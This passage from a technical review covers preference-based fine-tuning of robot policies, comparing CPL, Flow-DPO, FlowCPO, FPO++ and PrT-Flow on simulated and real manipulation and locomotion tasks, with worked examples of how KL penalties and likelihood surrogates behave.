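Hejna and colleagues tested CPL on six tasks from MetaWorld, a robot simulator, including opening a drawer and pressing a button. For each task, they ran a partly trained policy for 2,500 episodes and sampled 64-step clips. These policies succeeded between 16% and 60% of the time.

The team computed the preference labels rather than collecting them from people. They trained an expert policy to 100% success and used its value estimates to work out the regret of each clip. One dataset compared every pair of its 2,500 clips, for about 3.1 million comparisons. The other had 20,000 clips and 10,000 comparisons, with each clip appearing in just one.

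The first baseline used behavior cloning on all the clips and then on only the preferred ones. The second, P-IQL, trained a reward model on the comparisons and then used offline reinforcement learning, which needs no new attempts. The third, PPO with a KL penalty, also collected 3.84 million new state-action pairs, so it had far more data than the others. The averages below were calculated from the published success rates on the six tasks.

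| Observations and comparisons | Cloning | P-IQL | PPO | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object and arm positions, all pairs | 51.3% | 56.2% | 59.9% | 66.6% |
| Object and arm positions, 10,000 pairs | 51.4% | 63.1% | 59.6% | 67.9% |
| Images, all pairs | 53.3% | 61.5% | Not tested | 64.5% |
| Images, 10,000 pairs | 53.9% | 64.9% | Not tested | 65.4% |

CPL beat cloning on every task in every setting, which suggests that learning from dispreferred clips helps. It beat P-IQL, the reward-model method, much less consistently. With images and 10,000 comparisons, P-IQL did better on four of the six tasks, by 0.5 to 4.6 points. PPO also beat CPL on a few tasks, such as opening a door with the smaller set of comparisons (82.8% against 77.9%). With images, though, CPL trained faster than P-IQL (10.2 hours against 16.5) and used fewer parameters (2.1 million against 9.6 million).

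The labels followed the regret model exactly, so these experiments don't test whether people's preferences do. The labels probably didn't put P-IQL at a disadvantage, however, because its reward model could learn the advantage itself. Hejna and colleagues show that using the advantage as the reward leads to the same best policy and gives useful feedback at every step. The success rates are somewhat optimistic because each is the peak of a learning curve, averaged over eight neighbouring checkpoints. Finding that peak on a real robot would require testing many checkpoints.

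The version of CPL closest to DPO, which uses a cloned reference policy, worked in many settings. But the version with only the bias factor performed best, so a reference policy was not essential here. Cloning before CPL helped on some tasks and hurt on others.

### Results with human labels

Hejna and colleagues also used human comparisons of simulated walking and hopping robots. The "expert" datasets, which mix average and expert behaviour, had 100 labels each, and the "replay" datasets, recorded during training, had 500. To get more labels, they trained a model to predict which of two clips a person would prefer and used it to label many more pairs. The policy was a Gaussian with a trainable variance. One of the baselines, Preference Transformer, trains a reward model and then uses offline reinforcement learning.

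| Dataset | P-IQL | Preference Transformer | CPL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, expert | 99.9 | 110.2 | 109.2 |
| Walker, replay | 71.6 | 76.6 | 48.3 |
| Hopper, expert | 88.6 | 86.7 | 109.1 |
| Hopper, replay | 60.2 | 78.9 | 72.4 |

CPL was clearly best on one dataset and clearly worst on another. The team suggests that the Walker replay labels may not follow the regret model, because a single person produced them using rules set in advance. That is plausible, but it also means CPL can fail when raters don't follow the regret model, and developers usually don't know which model their raters follow.

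### What changes when densities have no ceiling

With a fixed variance, the policy can't raise its density by shrinking its spread. A token's probability can't exceed 1, but a Gaussian's peak density, $1/(s\sqrt{2\pi})$, grows without limit as the spread $s$ shrinks. Making the spread ten times smaller adds 2.3 nats to the log-density at the mean for each action dimension at each step.

Over a 64-step clip, that adds up to 147 nats for a single direction of movement. At $\alpha = 0.1$, this would raise the value inside CPL's $\sigma$ by 14.7 if the dispreferred clip's density stayed the same, making the loss negligible. A policy that recognizes the recorded states can therefore fit the labels by becoming very certain there, without learning much about the task.

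Narrow Gaussians also make the KL penalty extremely sensitive to small movements. For one direction of movement, the penalty is

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \log \frac{s_{\text{ref}}}{s_\theta} + \frac{s_\theta^2 + (\mu_\theta - \mu_{\text{ref}})^2}{2 s_{\text{ref}}^2} - \frac{1}{2}.$$

When the two spreads are equal, the only remaining term is the squared difference between the means divided by $2s^2$. The last column below gives the DPO margin for the earlier joystick pair, with 0.52 preferred to 0.50, after the mean has moved by 0.001.

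| Spread of both policies | Peak density | KL when means differ by 0.02 | DPO margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.02 nats | 0.002 |
| 0.01 | 40 | 2 nats | 0.2 |
| 0.001 | 399 | 200 nats | 20 |

At a spread of 0.001, DPO undershoots instead. With $\beta = 0.1$, moving the mean by 0.001, a tenth of the distance from 0.51 to the preferred action, cuts the pair's gradient weight from 0.5 to 0.12. The same $\beta$ can therefore be too weak for one policy and too strong for another that performs the same movements with less variation.

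A narrow reference also penalizes exploration. If the means are equal but the policy's spread is 0.1 and the reference's is 0.01, the penalty is 47 nats. Swapping the arguments of the KL divergence, as VPT does, reduces it to 1.8 nats, because the policy's larger variance is then in the denominator. With VPT's order, the penalty would therefore be less likely to become very large when the reference is too narrow, though it would still push the policy to become narrower.

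Hejna and colleagues had a related problem with their PPO baseline, which was very sensitive to the strength of the KL penalty. They suspect that the instability of KL in continuous spaces made this worse. Keeping the policy's spread at 0.5 or above was crucial for good results.

### Why cloned policies become too certain

*On Pathologies in KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning from Expert Demonstrations* (Rudner, Lu and colleagues) explains how reference policies become too narrow. Cloning rewards a Gaussian policy for predicting recorded actions with a small spread, but it doesn't constrain the spread in situations the recordings don't cover. In a simulated task where a five-fingered hand opens a door, the cloned policy's spread was small near the demonstrations and collapsed to almost zero away from them, so the KL penalty was strongest where the demonstrations gave the least guidance.

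The paper proves that, at a fixed distance from the reference's mean, the gradient from the penalty grows in proportion to $1/s_{\text{ref}}^2$. Its test with a fixed mean used variances of 0.01, 0.005 and 0.001, which correspond to standard deviations from 0.1 down to about 0.03. Smaller variances produced gradients too large for the computer to represent.

Setting a minimum spread wasn't enough to fix this. Suppose the reference's mean is wrong by 0.5 in an unfamiliar situation. With a variance of 0.01, roughly the minimum that Rudner and colleagues used for their cloned policies, the penalty for acting correctly is still 12.5 nats. With a variance of 1, it would be 0.125 nats. A useful reference therefore needs a spread that grows as the robot moves away from the situations in the recordings. Adding an entropy bonus during cloning, penalizing large network weights and averaging several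 networks all failed to produce this reliably.

Their remedy is a Gaussian process, which predicts an action by comparing the current state with every recorded state. With a single recorded state and a common measure of similarity, the variance of the prediction at distance $d$ from that state is $1 - e^{-d^2}$, which is 0.01 at a distance of 0.1, 0.63 at 1, and 0.98 at 2. The penalty then keeps the policy close to the demonstrations near recorded states and lets it explore elsewhere.

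To isolate the effect of the spread, the team gave several references the same mean, which opened the door about 80% of the time without tuning. When the spread came from neural networks, which placed their certainty badly, the tuned policies did much worse than this, reaching at most 20% and eventually declining. With the Gaussian process's spread, the tuned policy reached nearly 100%.

The full method opened the door in 90% of attempts after 100,000 interactions, while AWAC, the best earlier method, needed four times as many to match it. In a simulated running task, one demonstration of 1,000 steps worked as well as 15. The main drawback is that the computation needed to evaluate the reference grows with the square of the number of recorded steps. With 15,000 recorded steps, a round of training took 47 seconds instead of 12. VPT's 70,000 hours of video contain about 5 billion steps, so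 this remedy is not practical for a similar game agent without an approximation that takes much less computation. The policies also received joint and object positions, not images.

### Later losses for continuous control

Later papers have mostly changed what CPL compares or added other kinds of feedback.

Cho, Ju and colleagues (2025) object in *Policy-labeled Preference Learning* that CPL ignores who produced each clip. Suppose an expert earns 20 points by going left, while a beginner gets stuck on the left but earns 10 points by going right. Raters who judge the likely result may prefer left when watching the expert and right when watching the beginner. If a method treats both as the same optimal player, the conflicting preferences would wrongly look like randomness in the game.

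Their loss therefore considers how the player would probably have continued. If $\pi$ is the policy that produced the clip, the negative regret of an action is

$$\alpha\Big(\log \pi^*(a_t \mid s_t) - \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\Big[\sum_{l>0} \gamma^l\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot \mid s_{t+l}), \pi^*(\cdot \mid s_{t+l})\big)\Big]\Big).$$

The first term is CPL's, and the second penalizes the player for future differences from the best policy. Cho and colleagues report significant improvements on MetaWorld with data from several policies. Whether the second term is needed depends on the raters, because a rater who judges only the action shown has no reason to consider who took it. The method also requires the action probabilities of whoever produced each clip. These are available for simulated policies, but developers would have to estimate them for human players.

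The new term also brings back the problem with narrow Gaussians. The trained policy takes the place of $\pi^*$, so its variance is in the denominator of the KL. For dispreferred clips, a larger KL lowers the loss, and a policy with a trainable variance could increase the KL without limit by shrinking that variance.

Comparisons also can't show that both attempts were unacceptable. If two robots hit a person and one does it more efficiently, a preference loss still makes that robot's actions more likely. *Offline Safe Policy Optimization From Heterogeneous Feedback* (Gong, Varakantham and Kumar, 2026) therefore combines the log-ratio version of CPL with a safe or unsafe label on each clip. The safety loss raises the summed log-ratio of safe clips relative to the average over the data and lowers that of unsafe ones. It acts as a constraint on preference learning, and its S-shaped curve makes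 the gradient smaller for clips that are already far from the average.

Gong and colleagues tested the method, PRESA, on continuous control tasks with both synthetic and human feedback. They report that it learned safe policies with high rewards and outperformed methods that had access to the true rewards and safety costs.

CPL's bias factor only encourages actions in the data and doesn't identify which unfamiliar actions are bad. *Preference-based Policy Optimization from Sparse-reward Offline Dataset* addresses this by generating behaviour outside the data and using both that behaviour and recorded failures as the dispreferred side of the comparison. It reports substantially better results than earlier offline methods on tasks with rare rewards. The approach assumes that unfamiliar behaviour is usually worse than a recorded success, so it may discourage a better way of doing the task that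 is missing from the data.

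## Diffusion and flow policies: preference tuning without an exact likelihood

A Gaussian policy gives every action a density, but that density has only one peak. If half the demonstrators go around a cup on the left and half on the right, the peak may land on the cup. Diffusion and flow policies can represent both routes, and many recent robot models use them. But they generate actions without computing how likely those actions were, so DPO has no log-probabilities to compare.

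### From noise to an action chunk

A flow policy starts with random noise, one number for each number in the action chunk. In *FlowPRO* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), for example, the chunk for a two-armed robot has 50 time steps of 20 numbers each, or 1,000 numbers. A network takes in the camera images, the instruction and the current numbers, and predicts a velocity, which is how fast and in which direction each number should change. The policy moves the numbers a short way, predicts again and repeats. *TwinVLA* (2025), which also describes a policy for a two-armed robot, uses ten steps, each moving the chunk by a tenth of the predicted velocity.

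Training doesn't need to run these steps. It mixes a recorded chunk $a$ with random noise $\epsilon$ to get $a_t = (1-t)\epsilon + ta$, where $t$ runs from 0 (pure noise) to 1 (the finished chunk). The network learns to predict the velocity $a - \epsilon$ that leads from the noise to the chunk. Its average squared error on a chunk is

$$\ell_\theta(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{t,\epsilon}\big[\lVert v_\theta(a_t, t \mid s) - (a - \epsilon) \rVert^2\big].$$

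Diffusion policies work similarly, but usually predict the noise instead of the velocity.

Computing the exact density of a finished chunk requires tracking how much the flow squeezes or stretches the space of possible chunks. This is easy for a single joystick axis. If the flow squeezes noise with a spread of 1 into stick positions with a spread of 0.05, the density at the centre rises 20-fold, from 0.4 to 8. For a chunk of 1,000 numbers, the squeezing factor for one step is the determinant of a 1,000 by 1,000 matrix of derivatives. DPO would require computing these determinants at every step for both chunks in a pair, and then computing gradients through them. Many diffusion policies also add fresh noise at each step, so many paths can lead to the same chunk. The exact likelihood then requires summing over all those paths, as *Direct Diffusion Score Preference Optimization via Stepwise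 Contrastive Policy-Pair Supervision* (2025) explains for images.

### Errors in place of log-likelihoods

Wallace and colleagues avoided this calculation in Diffusion-DPO, a method for image generators. It replaces differences in log-likelihood with differences in prediction error. The flow version, Flow-DPO, came from video generation and uses the velocity error. Each item gets an implied reward

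$$r_\theta(s,a) = \frac{\beta}{2}\big(\ell_{\text{ref}}(s,a) - \ell_\theta(s,a)\big),$$

and the loss is $-\log \sigma\big(r_\theta(s,a_w) - r_\theta(s,a_l)\big)$, as in ordinary DPO.

Suppose the reference has an error of 0.40 on both chunks, and tuning changes this to 0.35 on the preferred chunk and 0.50 on the dispreferred one. The difference between the two improvements is $0.05 - (-0.10) = 0.15$. If tuning instead raises the errors to 0.60 and 0.75, the difference is still 0.15 and the loss is the same, even though the policy has become worse at producing both chunks. Likelihood displacement can therefore happen here too, and it appears as a higher error on the preferred chunk instead of a lower probability.

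The substitution involves several approximations. The method scores whole paths from noise to output instead of the output alone. It builds those paths by adding noise to the recorded output, because sampling the policy's own paths to that output is too difficult. *Rethinking Preference Alignment for Diffusion Models with Classifier-Free Guidance* (2026) lists two more approximations. Jensen's inequality turns the loss over a whole path into an upper bound that needs only one noise level at a time, and the standard training error replaces the log-likelihood of each step. Developers also choose how much each noise level counts. Wu and colleagues weight them all equally, while *ColorFLUX* (2026), on colouring old photographs, multiplies $\beta$ by $(1-t)^2$.

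With suitable weights, the error corresponds to a lower bound on the log-likelihood. *Flow Matching Policy Gradients* (McAllister, Ge et al., 2025) writes this bound as the true log-likelihood minus a non-negative gap. Reducing the error on the preferred chunk raises the bound, and therefore the chunk's minimum possible likelihood. Increasing the error on the dispreferred chunk lowers the bound, but the chunk may remain just as likely if the gap widens. The approximation is therefore less reliable for the dispreferred term, which is the part of the loss that distinguishes DPO from cloning.

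The joystick pair from earlier, with 0.52 preferred to 0.50, shows that the overshoot also survives. Suppose a flow policy always steers the noise towards one stick position $\mu$, initially 0.51. Its squared velocity error on a recorded position $a$ is then $(\mu - a)^2/(1-t)^2$. At $t = 0.5$, the scaled margin is

$$r_\theta(0.52) - r_\theta(0.50) = 0.08\,\beta\,(\mu - 0.51).$$

This grows linearly with $\mu$, as it did for the Gaussian. With $\beta = 25$, it reaches 1 at a stick position of 1.01, beyond the joystick's limit. The formula has one advantage over an exact density. This policy has no spread, so its exact log-ratio would be infinite or undefined, but its errors stay finite when $t$ is below 1.

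### Tests on simulated robots

In *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies* (2024), Shan, Fan and colleagues tested preference tuning on the six MetaWorld tasks that Hejna and colleagues had used for CPL. They cloned a diffusion policy from the recorded clips, then tuned it with a two-part loss. The first part compares the policy's errors on the preferred and dispreferred clips, without a reference policy. The second is a KL(reference, policy) penalty. Like VPT's penalty, it trains the policy to clone the reference, so they estimated it by continuing to clone the whole dataset, including the dispreferred clips.

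With 10,000 comparisons, the tuned diffusion policy averaged 71.3% success across the six tasks, against 67.9% for CPL. It beat CPL on four tasks and did worse on two, with its largest gain on opening a drawer (91.3% against 79.1%). The baseline scores match those in the CPL paper, so Shan and colleagues appear to have reused the published scores. CPL used a Gaussian policy, so the higher average could come from the change of policy, the change of loss, or both.

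Their ablation is more informative because it keeps the diffusion policy and changes only the loss. The table gives the change in success rate or score relative to the cloned policy before tuning. The last three rows are simulated walking, hopping and running tasks.

| Task | With KL(reference, policy) | Diffusion-DPO | No regularization |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open a door | +40% | +22% | −42% |
| Open a drawer | +47% | +7% | −74% |
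| Press a button | +59% | +61% | −100% |
| Walker | +75% | −89% | −95% |
| Hopper | +65% | −34% | −98% |
| HalfCheetah | +15% | −45% | −101% |

Diffusion-DPO improved the policies for all three arm tasks but made those for all three locomotion tasks worse. Shan and colleagues tracked the errors on the drawer and Walker tasks. Under Diffusion-DPO, the policy ranked more pairs correctly, but its error rose on both preferred and dispreferred clips. With the KL(reference, policy) penalty, neither error rose much.

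Shan and colleagues attribute the difference to the direction of the KL penalty, but the KL(reference, policy) version also adds a cloning term that pulls the policy back towards the data. In Diffusion-DPO, as in all DPO losses, the reference terms are constants, which change how strongly each pair affects training but never exert this pull. The experiment therefore shows that pulling the policy directly towards the data helps, but it is weaker evidence about which direction of KL is better.

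### Tests on a real two-armed robot

Wu and colleagues ran the most direct test of Flow-DPO on physical hardware. They tuned π0 and π0.5, two flow-based vision-language-action models, to pack cosmetics, fit a pen cap, insert a USB plug and pack a pencil case.

The two trajectories in each of their preference pairs start from the same point. When the robot is about to fail, an operator stops it and rewinds it to just before the mistake. A headset shows the earlier camera image so the operator can put the objects back where they were. The operator then demonstrates the correct movement, which becomes the preferred trajectory, and the robot's attempt becomes the dispreferred one. The two trajectories diverge after the first movement, so software constructs a smooth path from each point on the failed trajectory to the corrected one. This gives every state on the failed trajectory its own preferred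 and dispreferred chunk.

The ablation covered cosmetics packing after one round of tuning. "New positions" are places where no object had started in the original training data.

| Training loss | Familiar positions | New positions |
|---|---|---|
| Flow-DPO | 13% | 5% |
| Cloning the corrections | 90% | 75% |
| Flow-DPO and cloning | 87% | 70% |
| Flow-DPO and reward regularizer | 88% | 81% |
| All three | 94% | 91% |

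Plain Flow-DPO severely degraded the policy. The implied reward of the preferred actions fell to around −100, which means the tuned policy was much worse than the reference at producing the corrections, even though the margin between preferred and rejected actions stayed positive throughout.

Adding cloning prevented the collapse but still gave slightly lower success than cloning alone. The cloning term protects only the preferred actions, and Wu and colleagues found that the implied reward of the dispreferred ones kept falling without limit. They argue that this damaged the policy's other actions too. Their remedy is a regularizer that keeps both implied rewards near zero:

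$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\big[\log \sigma(r_\theta(s,a)) + \log \sigma(-r_\theta(s,a))\big].$$

If a network could set the two rewards independently, Flow-DPO would push them apart without limit. With the regularizer, the loss is lowest when the reward is about 0.76 for the preferred action and −0.76 for the dispreferred one. The regularizer also limits how much the preferred action's reward can increase, which may be why adding cloning still helped.

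In the main experiment, each score came from three training runs with 100 trials each. After three rounds, Wu and colleagues' full method averaged 95.5% across the four tasks with π0 and 96.5% with π0.5. Repeatedly cloning human corrections averaged 83.5% and 84.8%. A trajectory-level preference loss adapted from GRAPE averaged 90.3% and 92.3%, so DPO-style training doesn't always ruin a flow policy. The full method beat it on every task by 3 to 7 percentage points.

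*RoDiF* (2026) treats a diffusion policy's denoising steps and the robot's movements as one long decision process, derives a DPO loss for that process, and aims to tolerate incorrect human labels. McAllister and colleagues point out that methods that treat denoising steps as decisions multiply the number of decisions by the number of steps, typically 10 to 50, which makes it harder to find the decision that caused a success or failure.

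### Manifold drift

In several of these failures, the policy moves away from both recorded actions and produces something unlike either. Han, Liao and colleagues (2026) study this problem in image generation in *Manifold Drift in Flow Preference Optimization*. They model realistic images as a surface, or manifold, that occupies a tiny part of the space of all possible pixel values. Manifold drift occurs when preference tuning moves a model's outputs off the surface it learned in pretraining.

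Suppose two arms are carrying a tray, and the hands stay at nearly the same height in every recording. A rater prefers a lift that ends with the hands at 20 and 21 cm to one that ends with both at 10 cm. The rater's preference is about height, but the preferred lift also has a 1 cm tilt. If training keeps pushing along the difference between the two lifts, it increases the tilt too. Moving by five times that difference adds 5 cm of tilt.

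The exact solution to DPO's objective can't drift in this way, because it only reweights outputs the reference already produces. Han and colleagues prove that a small training step takes an output off the surface if any part of the movement is perpendicular to the surface, but they don't prove that every Flow-DPO step does this. Their strict definition also fits real flow models poorly, since a smooth flow that starts from Gaussian noise gives every possible output some density. In practice, drift means moving to outputs the reference would almost never produce.

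Han and colleagues tested their method, ThermoDPO, on a toy benchmark that measures both preference and realism. Flow-DPO scored 0.629, Flow-DPO with an added term that fits the preferred samples scored 0.857, and the weighted version of ThermoDPO scored 0.899. The simple fitting term therefore accounted for most of the gain over Flow-DPO. ThermoDPO also anchors training to the preferred samples, with a temperature that controls the strength of the anchor. On the image generator Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, they report that weighted ThermoDPO improved a text-rendering score by 47.5%.

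They tested no robots, but they expect drift to be more dangerous on robots, because an action unlike anything in the training data is unexpected behaviour. The results from Shan and Wu suggest that at least the basic problem also occurs in motor control. Both saw errors rise on preferred actions and performance then drop sharply, although neither measured the distance to a manifold. It is unknown whether ThermoDPO would fix the problem on a robot. Its anchor resembles the cloning term that Wu and colleagues added, which prevented the collapse, but the preference loss then gave no benefit.

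### FlowCPO and the missing lower limit

A month later, *FlowCPO* (Han, Liao and colleagues, 2026), by the same lead authors, addressed a related problem. A simplified Flow-DPO loss subtracts the error on dispreferred samples from the error on preferred ones. Since the error on dispreferred samples can grow without limit, the loss has no lower bound. The usual log-sigmoid keeps the loss from becoming negative, but the loss still decreases as the margin grows.

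FlowCPO replaces the subtraction with two errors that it adds together. It keeps a slowly updated copy of the policy, with velocity $v_{\text{old}}$, and forms two mixtures:

$$v^+ = (1-b)\,v_{\text{old}} + b\,v_\theta, \qquad v^- = (1+b)\,v_{\text{old}} - b\,v_\theta.$$

The first mixture, $v^+$, moves from the old copy towards the current policy, and the second, $v^-$, moves equally far in the opposite direction. Training fits $v^+$ to the preferred samples and $v^-$ to the dispreferred ones. Fitting $v^-$ therefore moves the current policy away from the dispreferred samples.

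In the joystick example with $b = 1$, the old copy steers towards 0.51. If the current policy steers towards 0.52, its mirror image steers towards 0.50. Both fit their targets exactly, so the loss is zero and training stops at the preferred position.

However, the old copy gradually follows the current policy. Once the old copy reaches 0.52, the loss is lowest when the current policy steers towards 0.53, and the process repeats. With equal weights on the two errors, the stick position in this example keeps drifting, even though the loss can never fall below zero. Halving the weight on the dispreferred error makes the position settle at 0.54. These results follow from the formula for a single pair and a policy with no spread. A short training run might end before the drift matters.

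The experiments again covered only image generation. When the reference model generated the preference pairs, FlowCPO scored 0.84 on following prompts and 0.87 on rendering text, while Flow-DPO scored 0.81 and 0.74. When the pairs came from elsewhere, the results were mixed, and simply fitting the preferred images did better on several measures. A robot's own attempts resemble the first case, while human corrections are closer to the second. The same formula could be applied to action chunks, but the image results are only weak evidence that it would help a robot.

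### Online learning with a substitute ratio

Reinforcement learning on fresh attempts can correct an overshoot, but PPO also needs likelihoods. It computes the ratio of an action's likelihood under the new policy to its likelihood under the old one, and limits how far that ratio can move in one update.

McAllister and colleagues' Flow Policy Optimization (FPO) substitutes flow-matching errors here too:

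$$\hat{\rho} = \exp\big(\hat{\ell}_{\text{old}}(s,a) - \hat{\ell}_\theta(s,a)\big).$$

The hats mark estimates from a few random draws of noise and flow time, with the same draws used for both policies. If an action does better than expected, training lowers the policy's error on it, which raises the ratio. The policy can use any method to turn noise into actions, because FPO never scores the intermediate steps.

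Too few draws bias the ratio upwards. Suppose the error falls by 1 in half the draws and rises by 1 in the other half. The average change is zero, so the ratio should be 1, but the average of the single-draw ratios is $(e + 1/e)/2 = 1.54$. FPO still outperformed PPO with Gaussian policies when using only one draw per action. The tests included ten simulated control tasks and a simulated humanoid, with all policies trained from scratch. *Reinforcement Fine-Tuning of Flow-Matching Policies for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) also uses the name FPO, but for a separate method with a similar ratio for models such as π0.

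FPO proved unstable on more realistic robots. Yi, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Flow Policy Gradients for Robot Control*, tried 27 combinations of settings on simulated walking robots without solving the problem. Their successor, FPO++, makes two changes. It computes and limits a separate ratio for each random draw, so one extreme draw no longer decides whether an action counts. It also treats bad actions more cautiously. For an action with advantage $A < 0$, it maximizes

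$$\hat{\rho} A - \frac{|A|}{2\varepsilon}(\hat{\rho} - 1)^2,$$

where $\varepsilon$ sets the size of the allowed change. With $\varepsilon = 0.05$, this is highest at a ratio of 0.95, so training pulls the ratio back if it falls further. Plain Flow-DPO has no such limit on how far it raises the error of a dispreferred action.

FPO++ trained four simulated walking robots reliably, and its policies also worked on two physical humanoids. One walked at a commanded speed, and the other followed recorded dances, runs and jumps lasting about two and a half minutes each. FPO++ also fine-tuned cloned policies on five simulated manipulation tasks, reaching high success rates faster than the original FPO and two methods that treat denoising steps as decisions.

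For manipulation, however, the developers turned off the cautious treatment of bad actions because it made results worse. They tested this by training a policy with a randomly initialized action network to lift a cube, rewarding only success. The policy reached 7% success with the cautious treatment and 73% with ordinary PPO clipping. A policy that almost always fails has to move far from its early actions, and the cautious treatment seems to prevent this. The best protection against over-penalizing bad actions therefore depends on how good the starting policy is and how often it gets a reward.

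In *Posterior Optimization with Clipped Objective for Bridging Efficiency and Stability* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), the policy generates several action chunks and a learned value function scores them. The policy then learns to imitate the chunks, each weighted in proportion to $e^{Q/\eta}$, where $Q$ is the chunk's estimated value and $\eta$ plays the role of $\beta$. This approximates the reweighted policy that DPO targets, without computing any likelihood. The method reached 96.7% success on four real-robot tasks within 50,000 steps of online training. Like FPO and FPO++, it learned from rewards instead of comparisons, although a reward model trained on comparisons could supply the rewards.

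### PrT-Flow: making the exact density affordable

*PrT-Flow* (Sun and Tan, October 2026) redesigns the flow network so that the final density is easy to compute. Each step passes the chunk's numbers through a series of increasing curves, and each curve's shape can depend on earlier numbers but not later ones. The matrix of derivatives is then triangular, so its determinant is the product of the curves' slopes. For two numbers with slopes of 0.5 and 0.8, the step shrinks the volume to 0.4 of its original size, so the density rises by a factor of 2.5. Rotations between the curves let all the numbers influence each other without changing the volume.

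If the policy starts from noise $z$ and step $k$ has log-determinant $d_k$, the finished chunk has log-density

$$\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s) = \log \phi(z) - \sum_k d_k - \sum_j \log(1 - a_j^2).$$

Here $\phi$ is the Gaussian density of the noise, and the last sum accounts for a final function that keeps every action between −1 and 1.

Despite these restrictions, PrT-Flow matched or slightly outperformed other policies in two simulated tests. On lifting a cube, it succeeded in 96% of 50 trials after imitation learning, the same as a diffusion policy. On moving three cubes into place, it reached 96% after reinforcement learning, against 92% for the better of two versions of an earlier flow method, a difference of only two trials out of 50. In both tests, PrT-Flow received object and robot positions instead of images, and its chunks had at most 28 numbers.

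PrT-Flow would allow ordinary DPO because every step is reversible. Developers could run a recorded chunk backwards to the noise that would have produced it, adding up the log-determinants along the way. Doing this with both the tuned policy and the frozen reference gives the exact log-ratio. Sun and Tan mention likelihood ratios and KL penalties as possible uses, but tested only imitation and reward-based reinforcement learning. Others have had little time to try DPO with PrT-Flow.

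Scoring recorded chunks would be slower than generating new ones. The network processes all the numbers in a chunk at once when generating, but scoring runs it backwards, and it then has to recover the numbers one at a time because each curve depends on the numbers before it. The three-cube policy has 25 numbers per chunk, four steps and four sets of curves per step, so scoring a chunk would take 400 sequential operations, compared with 16 for generating one. With the same design, scoring the two-armed robot's 1,000-number chunks would take 16,000 each. An exact density would also leave the pairwise loss unchanged, so DPO on PrT-Flow could still push a joystick past its target.
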